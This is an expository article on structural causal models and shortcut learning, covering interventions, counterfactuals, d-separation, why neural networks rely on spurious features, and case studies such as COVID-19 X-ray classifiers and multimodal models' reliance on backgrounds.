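# Using structural causal models to tell causal mechanisms from spurious correlations in learned predictors

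## Structural causal models and what they say about prediction

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations describing how each variable in a system arises from its causes. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists use SCMs to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system, which correlations alone do not show. In machine learning, a predictor is a function f that takes an input X and returns a guess at a target Y. It learns statistical relations from its training data, and some of those relations break when circumstances change. An SCM of the task gives reasons to expect particular relations to last and others to fail.

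In a stock example, the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that this gives politicians no reason to think more storks would mean more babies. A third factor, such as economic development, may drive both. A predictor can rely on stork numbers for as long as the two stay linked in this way, and accuracy scores computed on data from the same conditions will not reveal a problem.

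### The equations and the graph

An SCM over variables V1, …, Vn contains one assignment per variable:

```
Vi := fi(PAi, Ni)
```

Here PAi stands for the causal parents of Vi, the other variables in the model that affect it directly. Ni is a noise term for everything else that affects Vi, and fi is a deterministic function. The noise terms must be independent of one another, and no variable may indirectly cause itself. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) bases the independence requirement on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or something causes both. Dependent noise terms would mean that the modeller had left out a common cause.

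The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats an SCM as a computer program that generates one case by drawing the noise terms at random and running the lines in order. The sign := means assignment from right to left, so a line does not run backwards. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) illustrates this with a book on a desk. Pushing the book with more force changes where it ends up, but moving the book does not change the force of a push that nobody has made yet. Each line of the program is called a mechanism, as is the conditional distribution P(Vi | PAi), which the line's function and noise term together determine.

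One small model is enough to show most of what matters. It comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and has three lines:

```
X1 := N1
Y  := X1 + NY
X2 := Y + N2
```

We assume for now that all three noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. As an example, X1 could be a person's exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a lung disease, and X2 the reading on a lung test, each measured as a deviation from its population average. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to its child, giving X1 → Y → X2. No arrow runs directly from X1 to X2, so exposure can affect the test reading only through the disease.

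### Seeing, setting and supposing

An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant and is usually written in the form do(X2 = 5). A soft intervention changes the function or the noise but keeps some of the variable's dependence on its causes.

Suppose a doctor sees a reading of X2 = 5. In the model, Y has variance 2, X2 has variance 3, and their covariance is 2, so the reading is good evidence of disease, and the doctor should expect a severity of (2/3) × 5, or about 3.33. Past exposure was probably above average too, with an expected value of about 1.67. Now suppose a technician jams the instrument so that it always reads 5. The last line of the program becomes X2 := 5, while the lines for X1 and Y stay the same. Severity still averages 0, with variance 2, because fixing the reading does nothing to the patients'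 lungs.

Observing X1 and setting it sometimes give the same distribution for Y. Severity has mean 2 and variance 1 among people who happen to have X1 = 2, and it would have the same mean and variance if we set everyone's exposure to 2. The results agree because nothing in the model causes both X1 and Y. If something did, they would differ, and this difference is called confounding.

Observational data alone cannot determine which way the arrows point. Suppose an alternative program first draws X2 with variance 3, then computes Y := (2/3)X2 plus noise of variance 2/3, and finally X1 := Y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. If its noise terms are normal, like those of the original, it generates exactly the same joint distribution, so no amount of passively collected data can distinguish the two programs. Yet in the alternative program, jamming the instrument at 5 would raise average severity to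 3.33. Choosing between the programs requires experiments, knowledge of lungs and instruments, or data gathered under changing conditions.

A counterfactual concerns a particular case rather than a population. For example, we might ask what the test would have read for a patient with X1 = 2, Y = 3 and X2 = 3.5 if the severity had been 5. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) works through the standard three-step procedure on a very similar model.

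1. Infer the noise. From the three observed values, N1 = 2, NY = 1 and N2 = 0.5.
2. Change the equation. Replace the line for Y with Y := 5.
3. Recompute with the same noise. X1 stays at 2, and X2 becomes 5 + 0.5 = 5.5.

This patient's test result is half a point higher than the severity, for reasons outside the model, and the recipe keeps that half-point difference. Forcing severity to 5 across the whole population would give test results that vary around an average of 5.

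Another way to understand "had the severity been 5" is to keep all the equations and suppose different noise. Perhaps exposure had been 4, or the patient had been frailer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call these backtracking counterfactuals and show that the answer can depend on which noise term one alters. The interventional reading requires no such choice, and it is what "counterfactual" normally means in work with SCMs.

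Counterfactuals depend on more of the model than interventions do. Suppose the equation for X2 were "Y + N2 if Y is below 4, and Y − N2 otherwise". Because normal noise is symmetric, every observational distribution and every effect of an intervention would stay the same. But the patient's counterfactual reading would be 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 instead of 5.5. No data, even from experiments, can show which reading is right, because nobody observes the same patient with both severities. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, similarly objects that counterfactual estimates in general have no ground truth to check them against.

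### Separate mechanisms and stable predictions

All of these calculations rely on the assumption that changing one line leaves the others alone, which the algebra does not guarantee. The assumption goes by several names (autonomy, modularity, independent mechanisms), and Schölkopf and colleagues trace it back to early work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. In their 2021 formulation, changing one mechanism does not change another, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. Their example is the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, and so different joint distributions of altitude and temperature. But the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should roughly carry over from one country to the other, while P(altitude | temperature) need not.

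*Causality in the human niche* (2025) illustrates modularity with a garden hose. Turning on the hose wets the ground but does not affect how rain wets it. The paper calls modularity foundational because the standard calculus for deriving the effects of interventions would not exist without it.

Suppose someone intervenes on any of the equations except Y's own, Y := X1 + NY. The noise NY keeps its distribution and remains independent of X1. Among cases with X1 = 2, Y therefore still equals 2 plus noise with the same distribution, however X1 came to be 2. In general, P(Y | PAY), the distribution of the target given its causal parents, stays fixed under every intervention that leaves the target's own equation unchanged. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) concludes that a classifier trained only on the causal parents will be invariant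 under such interventions.

P(Y | X2), by contrast, can change when any of the three mechanisms changes. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(X2 | Y) × P(Y), and P(Y) depends on the mechanisms that produce X1 and Y. The table shows the effect of a few such changes.

| Change to the model | Average Y when X1 = 2 | Average Y when X2 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.33 |
| Exposure varies more (N1 has variance 4) | 2 | 4.17 |
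| Test is noisier (N2 has variance 4) | 2 | 1.67 |
| Test has its sign reversed (X2 := −Y + N2) | 2 | −3.33 |
| Disease responds more strongly (Y := 3X1 + NY) | 6 | 4.55 |

In the last row, the intervention changes Y's own equation, so the protection no longer holds. Predicting severity from the test reading means inferring a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues named this anticausal prediction in 2012, and many machine learning tasks have this form.

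The protection also depends on observing all the relevant causes. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) requires Y to have the same function and noise distribution in every setting, and the noise to be independent of Y's parents in each. A hidden common cause violates the independence condition. Suppose an unrecorded factor H, such as poverty, has variance 1, and each unit of H adds one unit to exposure and a further unit directly to severity. People observed with X1 = 2 now have an average severity of 3, because high exposure is also a sign of high H. If N1 has variance 4 instead, that average falls to 2.4, although the equation for Y is unchanged.

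Modularity is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. Beretta gives the example of a competition that selects the ten best entrants. If everybody's score rises by five points, the same ten people win, so a function from each person's own score to their result would change merely because other people's scores did. Modularity can also fail in living systems. A vaccination campaign is meant to act on the presence of a virus, but the virus may adapt to the vaccine, which changes a mechanism that nobody targeted. Beretta concludes that modularity should be read as an approximation that is good enough for some purposes. That seems right, and it means a modeller has to defend the assumption for the particular changes expected. For example, an instrument fault probably leaves the biology of a disease alone, but a published scoring rule may well change the behaviour of the people it scores.

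### Reading independences off the graph

A graph also implies which variables should be statistically independent, which makes parts of a causal model testable. Nearly all of these independences follow from three small patterns in the graph.

In a chain such as X1 → Y → X2, X1 and X2 are statistically dependent, but they become independent once Y is known. For example, if X1 is exposure, Y is disease severity and X2 is a test reading, exposure doesn't help predict the test reading once severity is known.

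In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. In a toy population from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, half the people exercise, and they never become overweight or develop heart disease. Each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. Heart disease affects 1/6 of the whole population but 1/3 of overweight people, so weight predicts it. Among people who do not exercise, the rate is 1/3 whatever their weight. Conditioning on exercise, the common cause, therefore removes the association. Forcing everyone to be overweight would leave the overall rate of heart disease at 1/6.

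Conditioning on a collider, a variable that two arrows point into, can create an association between its independent causes. Suppose diseases A and B are independent in the population, each affects 10% of people, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and no one else. Among patients with A, 10% have B, while all patients without A have B. Conditioning on admission has therefore created a strong negative association between the diseases. This is Berkson's paradox, and it is the usual way that selecting which cases enter a dataset produces correlations that no mechanism explains.

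In larger graphs, two variables are independent given what is known if every path between them is blocked, a condition called d-separation. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Knowing the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path, and a collider blocks it unless the collider or one of its descendants is known. An open path usually makes the variables dependent, but not always. For example, a cause can raise an outcome directly and lower it by the same amount through an intermediate variable, leaving no correlation. Researchers who infer graphs from data normally assume faithfulness, which means that such exact cancellations do not occur.

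The result about stable predictions follows from the same rules. We can represent the setting in which a case arose as a node E, with arrows into X1 and X2 because both of their equations differ between settings. Two paths connect E to Y. Conditioning on X1 blocks E → X1 → Y, and the collider at X2 blocks E → X2 ← Y as long as we don't condition on X2. So Y is independent of E given X1, which means P(Y | X1) is the same in every setting. Conditioning on X2 opens the second path, so the relationship between the inputs and Y may change between settings even if the predictor also uses X1. If the settings differed only in exposure, with no arrow from E to X2, a predictor could safely use both inputs. Whether a feature is stable therefore depends on which changes we expect, and an effect of the target is sometimes safe to use.

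### Environments, training and error elsewhere

The settings that E stands for are called environments. A hospital, a country or a year can be an environment if its data differ from the rest because of interventions on some of the mechanisms. An intervention doesn't have to be intentional, so a new supplier of test equipment can count as one.

Ordinary training ignores environments. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the training data and picks the predictor with the smallest average loss, where the loss ℓ(f(X), Y) measures how bad a guess is, for instance by its squared error. Statistical theory gives good guarantees for this procedure when future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. To describe what happens when they do not, write Rᵉ(f) for the expected loss of f in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues define the out-of-distribution error as the worst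 case:

```
R_OOD(f) = max of Rᵉ(f) over all environments e in E_all
```

E_all contains the environments in which the predictor might be used, including ones absent from training. For the three-variable model, E_all allows any change to the equations of X1 and X2. It also allows the amount of noise in Y to vary within finite limits, since this does not change the best prediction if the noise keeps the same average.

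A predictor that guesses Y equals X1 has a squared error of 1, the variance of NY, in every environment that leaves Y's equation unchanged. A predictor that guesses (2/3)X2 has an error of only 0.67 in the original model, so selecting by training error would favor it. But its error rises to 2 with the noisier test from the table and to 6 with the sign reversed. If the instrument is jammed, the error grows without limit as the stuck value increases, so the X1 predictor is better by the worst-case standard.

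Which predictor is better depends on which environments E_all includes. If the only expected change is extra noise in the test, the predictor built on X2 remains better until the variance of N2 exceeds 1.75.

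## Why predictors trained on observational data learn shortcuts

A predictor has learned a shortcut when it relies on a spurious attribute that correlates with the target in the training data, and fails once that correlation changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many of deep learning's failures share this underlying cause. They also pointed to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, so shortcuts may be common to learning systems in general.

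A predictor learns a shortcut only if the data contain an association it can use and training leads it to use that association instead of the intended feature. Better data collection can remove the association, but it does not explain why a network would rely on the grass to identify a cow when the cow itself is clearly visible.

### Where spurious associations come from

A common cause can link the target to an irrelevant attribute. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that diagnoses a condition from clinical notes written at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write.

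Suppose 80% of patients at hospital A have the condition, and the hospital prints a standard header on 90% of its notes. At hospital B the figures are 20% and 10%. Within each hospital, the header is independent of the diagnosis. But if each hospital supplies half of the notes, a rule that predicts the condition exactly when the header appears is right 74% of the time. At a new hospital where every note has the header and 20% of patients have the condition, the same rule is right 20% of the time.

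Selection creates an association when the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on both the target and the attribute. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a photo collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Selection could produce this pattern even if cows and camels were equally common on grass and on sand. If people uploaded every photo of a cow on grass or a camel on sand, but only one in nine of the other photos, 90% of the uploaded photos taken on grass would show cows. Uploading plays the same role here as hospital admission does in Berkson's paradox. A network can classify most of the collection by the colour of the ground, but it will then misclassify a cow at the beach.

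A feature can also predict the target because the target causes it, without any common cause or selection. For example, the severity of the disease affects the lung test reading, so the reading predicts severity. Such a feature counts as spurious only if we expect the mechanism that produces it to change, for example because a laboratory replaces its instrument.

Standard evaluation hides all three kinds of association. Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, so an association in one set also appears in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers working under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar writers. Mixing discarded information about what varies from writer to writer,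 which is needed to tell stable features from unstable ones.

### The price of a stable predictor

The three-variable model from the previous section, in which Y is X1 plus noise NY and X2 is Y plus noise N2, shows why ordinary training uses an effect of the target. Let X1 and NY now have variance s, while N2 keeps its variance of 1. We can treat X1 and X2 as two measurements of Y, with error variances s and 1. Least squares weights each by the inverse of its error variance, which gives

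```
prediction    = X1 × 1/(s+1) + X2 × s/(s+1)
squared error = s/(s+1)
```

At s = 10, the weights are 0.09 on X1 and 0.91 on X2, and the squared error is 0.91. A predictor that uses only X1, the cause, has an error of 10. Putting most of the weight on X2 is therefore correct under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and more data of the same kind would not change that. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) notes that nothing in the ERM objective separates causal from spurious features within a single training environment.

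Suppose the test instrument jams at 0. The fitted prediction becomes X1/11, which misses Y by (10/11)X1 + NY. Its squared error is (100/121) × 10 + 10, or about 18.3, while the predictor that uses only X1 still has an error of 10. The table includes two further changes.

| Environment | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X1 only |
|---|---|---|
| As in training, s = 10 | 0.91 | 10 |
| Instrument jams at 0 | 18.3 | 10 |
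| Instrument jams at 10 | 100.9 | 10 |
| Less noise in X1 and Y, s = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.1 |

The instrument in the last row works properly, but the weights that suited s = 10 are wrong for s = 0.1, where the best predictor puts 0.91 on X1 and 0.09 on X2.

The X1 predictor is stable, but under the training conditions it has eleven times the error of the fitted one. If the instrument sometimes jams at 0, switching to the X1 predictor lowers the average error only when the fault affects more than 52% of patients. If it jams at 10, the threshold is 9%. The worst-case standard doesn't account for these frequencies, but anyone choosing between the two predictors should want at least a rough idea of how likely and how large the changes are.

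In this model, X1 leaves much of Y unexplained, so X2 adds information. Not every task is like this. An animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel, yet networks trained to do so still rely on backgrounds. Explaining why requires looking at how networks learn.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, tends to find simple decision rules. Researchers had often cited this tendency, called simplicity bias, to explain why large networks work well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

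They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. A "linear" feature needs only one piece, because positive cases are on one side of zero and negative cases are on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because positive and negative cases alternate across five bands.

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of a feature among the test cases, which broke its link to the label. In one experiment, the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and the simple feature was enough to predict every label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features did not change how well it separated positive from negative cases.

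The same thing happened with images. Each picture in a second dataset had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with 0s paired with cars and 1s with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy from the digits and ignored the photographs, although one of the four could reach 95.4% on the photographs alone.

In a third experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while every complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Networks trained with it relied on it exclusively and scored about 95% on test data. Their accuracy on the training data was at least 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. Here the bias reduced accuracy even though the training and test data came from the same distribution.

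Shah and colleagues built these datasets with features that differ greatly in simplicity, and they only conjecture that real spurious features are the simpler ones. It isn't obvious, for example, that a pasture is a simpler feature than a cow. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observed that work in this area had relied on semi-synthetic data because it lacked a general definition of a feature, and they rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

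### Margins and majority groups

Predictors don't learn shortcuts only because shortcuts are simpler. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which a linear boundary on the intended features classified every case correctly, while the spurious feature predicted the label correctly only some of the time. Classifiers trained by gradient descent still used the spurious feature.

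Part of the reason is geometric. When a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent with the usual losses slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the one with the smallest weights that still gives every training case a score of at least 1 in the correct direction.

Suppose each photo has a shape score, positive for cows, and a background score of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The many cows on grass include some hard cases with a shape score of only 0.2. The few cows on sand all happen to be easy, with a shape score of 1. Camels follow the same pattern with negative shape scores and the backgrounds swapped.

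- Using shape alone takes a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.
- Using both takes weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background. The hard cow on grass scores 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and the easy cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1.

The two weights together have a length of 1.79, well below 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the background even though shape alone could separate all the photos. A hard cow on sand scores 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a camel.

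Real data seem to have this structure. Nagarajan and colleagues found on two standard image datasets that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of training cases. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. A small minority group therefore needs much smaller weights than the full dataset. If r is the ratio of the two, and the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, they prove for their class of tasks that its weight satisfies

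```
1 − 2√r  ≤  weight on spurious feature  ≤  1/r − 1
```

At r = 0.04, the spurious feature's weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the feature lowers a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a case that had scored 1. At r = 1, the upper bound is 0 and the classifier does not use the feature in this way.

Majority groups can also make a predictor rely on a shortcut without any hard cases. Suppose shape is always +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background agrees with it in 90% of photos. The max-margin classifier ignores the background here, but training never runs long enough to reach that classifier. The first step of gradient descent raises the weight on shape in proportion to 1 and the weight on background in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The background's weight relative to shape's then falls only as roughly 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires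 squaring the training time.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect separately in neural networks. Their control dataset contained every image twice, once with the spurious feature agreeing with the label and once with it disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature had to come from the imbalance. Networks trained on the unbalanced data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

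The share of cases that must carry a spurious association before a network learns the shortcut depends on the task. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) generated data from a causal graph in which a label A affects a second label B, and both affect the input. They trained networks to predict A, with the features of B as the potential shortcut, and added cases in which an intervention on B had broken the association between A and B. On an easy task, ordinary training found the right boundary until about 99% of the cases carried the association.

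On harder tasks, the effect of network size depended on what made the task hard. Larger networks relied less on the shortcut than smaller ones when the correct boundary was complex, but more when the classes overlapped so that no boundary could be perfect, especially if few training cases went against the association. These were all small networks trained on toy data, but the reversal is a good reason to doubt any general rule that bigger models are safer.

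### How easily a network can extract a feature

Networks may rely on backgrounds because backgrounds fill so much of the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden features, a core feature and a shortcut, and controlled availability by multiplying one feature's contribution to the input. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers counted only reliance beyond that level. Networks showed this excess reliance when the shortcut predicted 85% of labels and the core feature predicted 90%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. The excess was larger in deeper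 networks and small in linear models.

They then represented the two features as a coloured circle and a coloured square. An image network relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset for classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds, in which most birds appear against a matching background. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on birds shown against a mismatched background. These are interventions on the images, so they are better evidence of a cause than a correlation between background size and error would be.

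The mathematical analysis covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Suppose a feature has amplification a, and its class averages lie μ standard deviations from zero. A more available feature dominates if it also has the larger product a × μ. A feature with 85% predictivity has μ = 1.04, and one with 90% has μ = 1.28, so in theory amplifying the less predictive feature by about 1.24 is enough to make it dominate. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof assumes that cases cluster tightly around their class averages.

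Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data with more spread and also found a preference for shortcuts. They break the network's output into patterns that the network learns at different speeds. The remaining error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is training time and λ is specific to the pattern. Patterns that match large groups of similar cases have a larger λ, so the network learns them first.

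The preference also persists after training ends. Suppose the average of each group lies at distance m from zero in a direction of its own. With squared-error training, the size of the weight on group k's direction is

```
w_k = πk m / (V + πk m²)
```

where πk is the group's share of the data and V is the average variance within groups. Take m = 1 and V = 1. A group with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31, and a group with 5% gets 0.048, a ratio of 6.5. If V is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly equal. The reason is that when cases are widely scattered, a direction that helps a small group adds noise to everyone else's predictions, so least squares shrinks its weight.

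Some earlier researchers blamed large margins for shortcuts and proposed a popular remedy, a penalty on large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, a very strong penalty just moves the decision boundary towards the one that squared-error training produces, which favors majority groups in the same way. Large margins are therefore only one cause of shortcuts.

Lim and colleagues also report that a pretrained image network learned shortcut labels more easily than the true labels on Waterbirds and on a dataset of celebrity faces. This is weaker support than the theory provides, because they identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions.

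### Shortcuts in real predictors

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online sources, and the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any feature that always differed between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

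The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on internal tests and poorly on external ones. This surprised DeGrave and colleagues, who had expected fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

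A drop like this could have causes other than shortcuts. For instance, images in scientific papers may show unusually visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and also when they used simpler models.

They then edited the X-rays by swapping the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources. In one pair of images, giving the negative image the positive image's marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The opposite swap divided the positive image's odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four of these had a larger effect. Removing the markers would not solve the problem, because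 Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, can also act as shortcuts.

External tests can also miss shortcuts. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both the US-based and the Spanish data, so a network that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy in the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. A good external result is reassuring only to the extent that the suspected associations do not hold in the new data.

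Shortcuts are also well documented in image classifiers. Hermann and colleagues review evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, classify objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled. Models trained on text use shortcuts too, such as negation words in language inference and answer length in reward models.

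### Shortcuts in multimodal models

The evidence so far is that large pretrained models that take both images and text still rely on backgrounds, even though they are trained on far more varied data than the networks in these experiments. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models, including Qwen3.5, a February 2026 model added in a later version of the paper.

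Their procedure has four steps.

1. GPT-4 lists things that often appear alongside an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks photos by how clearly they show each of these cues.
3. The model under test answers whether the object is present, both for the photos that rank highest for the cue and for those that rank lowest.
4. For each object, they keep the cue that makes the largest difference.

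They ran this separately on photos with the object and photos without it. The table gives average results for COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object recognised, with cue | Object recognised, without cue | False report, with cue | False report, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
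| LLaVA 1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model missed more objects when their usual surroundings were absent, and reported more objects that weren't there when those surroundings were present. Qwen3.5 looks better than Qwen2-VL here, but its recognition fell more without the cue on a subset of ImageNet, by 13.8 points against 6.7. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their results to compare models directly.

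Keeping only the strongest of many candidate cues inflates the estimated gaps, although Hosseini and colleagues did compare theirs with a random baseline. The recognition results also come from observational comparisons. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or more oddly lit than one on a street, which would make it harder for any viewer to recognise. The false reports are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because those images contain no hydrant whose size or lighting could explain the error. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures may not show how the strongest current systems behave.

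Telling a model to avoid the shortcut did not reliably help. Hosseini and colleagues instructed three of the models to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds. On photos with the cue but without the object, false reports of the object rose in all three, including from 9.5% to 16.4% for Qwen2-VL. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the image before answering cut its false reports to 4.0%, but its recognition of objects without their usual surroundings fell from 91.9% to 82.3%.

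At least part of the problem arises before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model to use. Recognition still fell by about 6 points on average when the cue was absent, similar to the drop for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset.

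## Drawing the causal graph of a task and deriving which independences should hold

The first practical step against shortcuts like these is to draw a causal graph of the task, which can be rough. It should show whether the input X causes the target Y or the reverse, which attribute Z of the input should not affect the prediction, and how Z came to predict Y in the data. The graph then implies a statistical independence that every acceptable predictor must satisfy and that an analyst can check on ordinary test data.

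Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues worked out most of this method for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They wanted to understand a common kind of test, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checking whether the predicted sentiment stays the same.

### Does the input cause the target?

A predictor maps X to Y whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so the causal direction has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, suggest asking which of the two existed first. The text causes the label if annotators labelled existing texts, and the label causes the text if people wrote texts to fit a given label. This rule assumes that whoever produced the later item worked from the earlier one, rather than the two merely sharing a source.

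In doubtful cases, it can help to imagine changing one variable and consider whether the other would change too. If we rewrote an article before an annotator summarised it, the summary would probably change, but rewriting the summary would not change the article. The table gives examples from Jin and colleagues and the handwritten digits example from Schölkopf and colleagues.

| Task | What came first | Direction |
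|---|---|---|
| Summarise an article | The article | Causal |
| Mark the grammar of a sentence | The sentence | Causal |
| Guess an author's attributes from a text | The attributes | Anti-causal |
| Read a handwritten digit | The intention to write that digit | Anti-causal |
| Answer questions in the SQuAD dataset | The answer, for which annotators then wrote a question | Anti-causal |
| Answer questions in the Natural Questions dataset | The question, typed into a search engine | Causal |

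The two question-answering datasets have different causal directions, although the task is the same. The direction can also differ between medical imaging datasets. If the label for a chest X-ray comes from a laboratory test, the task is anti-causal, because the infection causes both the image and the test result. If a radiologist labels the X-ray by looking at it, the image causes the label.

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, note that we often want to recover an object, a feeling or a physical quantity from the traces it leaves. In these anti-causal tasks, a predictor has to run a mechanism backwards, which can be much harder than running it forwards, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying two primes.

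### Who decides what should not matter?

Write X(z) for the input we would have seen if Z had been z, with all noise terms held fixed. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

```
f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))   for all values z and z' of Z
```

The definition leaves the choice of Z to the analyst. For example, Veitch and colleagues say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment depends on the application.

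Some researchers have tried to avoid this judgement by treating every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy language to show why this fails. Each sentence consists of a food, "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Suppose half the sentences are about pizza, of which 80% are positive, and half are about sushi, of which only 20% are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts positive sentiment, although swapping it for "sushi" would never change a sentence's sentiment.

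Conversely, a word can affect the sentiment without predicting it by itself. Suppose half the positive sentences combine "was" with a good adjective and half combine "wasn't" with a bad one, while the negative sentences are split evenly between the two remaining combinations. Then neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. The analyst can't determine from correlations which words ought to matter, and Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of "spurious" requires knowledge of the task.

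The analyst also needs a record of Z, or at least a proxy for it. If Z is the sentiment of a product review, for example, the reviewer's star rating can serve as a proxy.

### How the attribute came to predict the target

Veitch and colleagues use two running examples. In the first, a shopping site uses a review's text to predict whether readers will vote the review helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the votes. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, but the analyst thinks sentiment shouldn't affect it.

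In the second, a predictor guesses a film's star rating from the text of a review, which the reviewer wrote to express that rating. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, changes the prediction, but the analyst thinks genre shouldn't matter.

An attribute can come to predict the target in several ways.

- **Confounding.** People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may be quicker to vote a review helpful. The type of product then affects both sentiment and votes.
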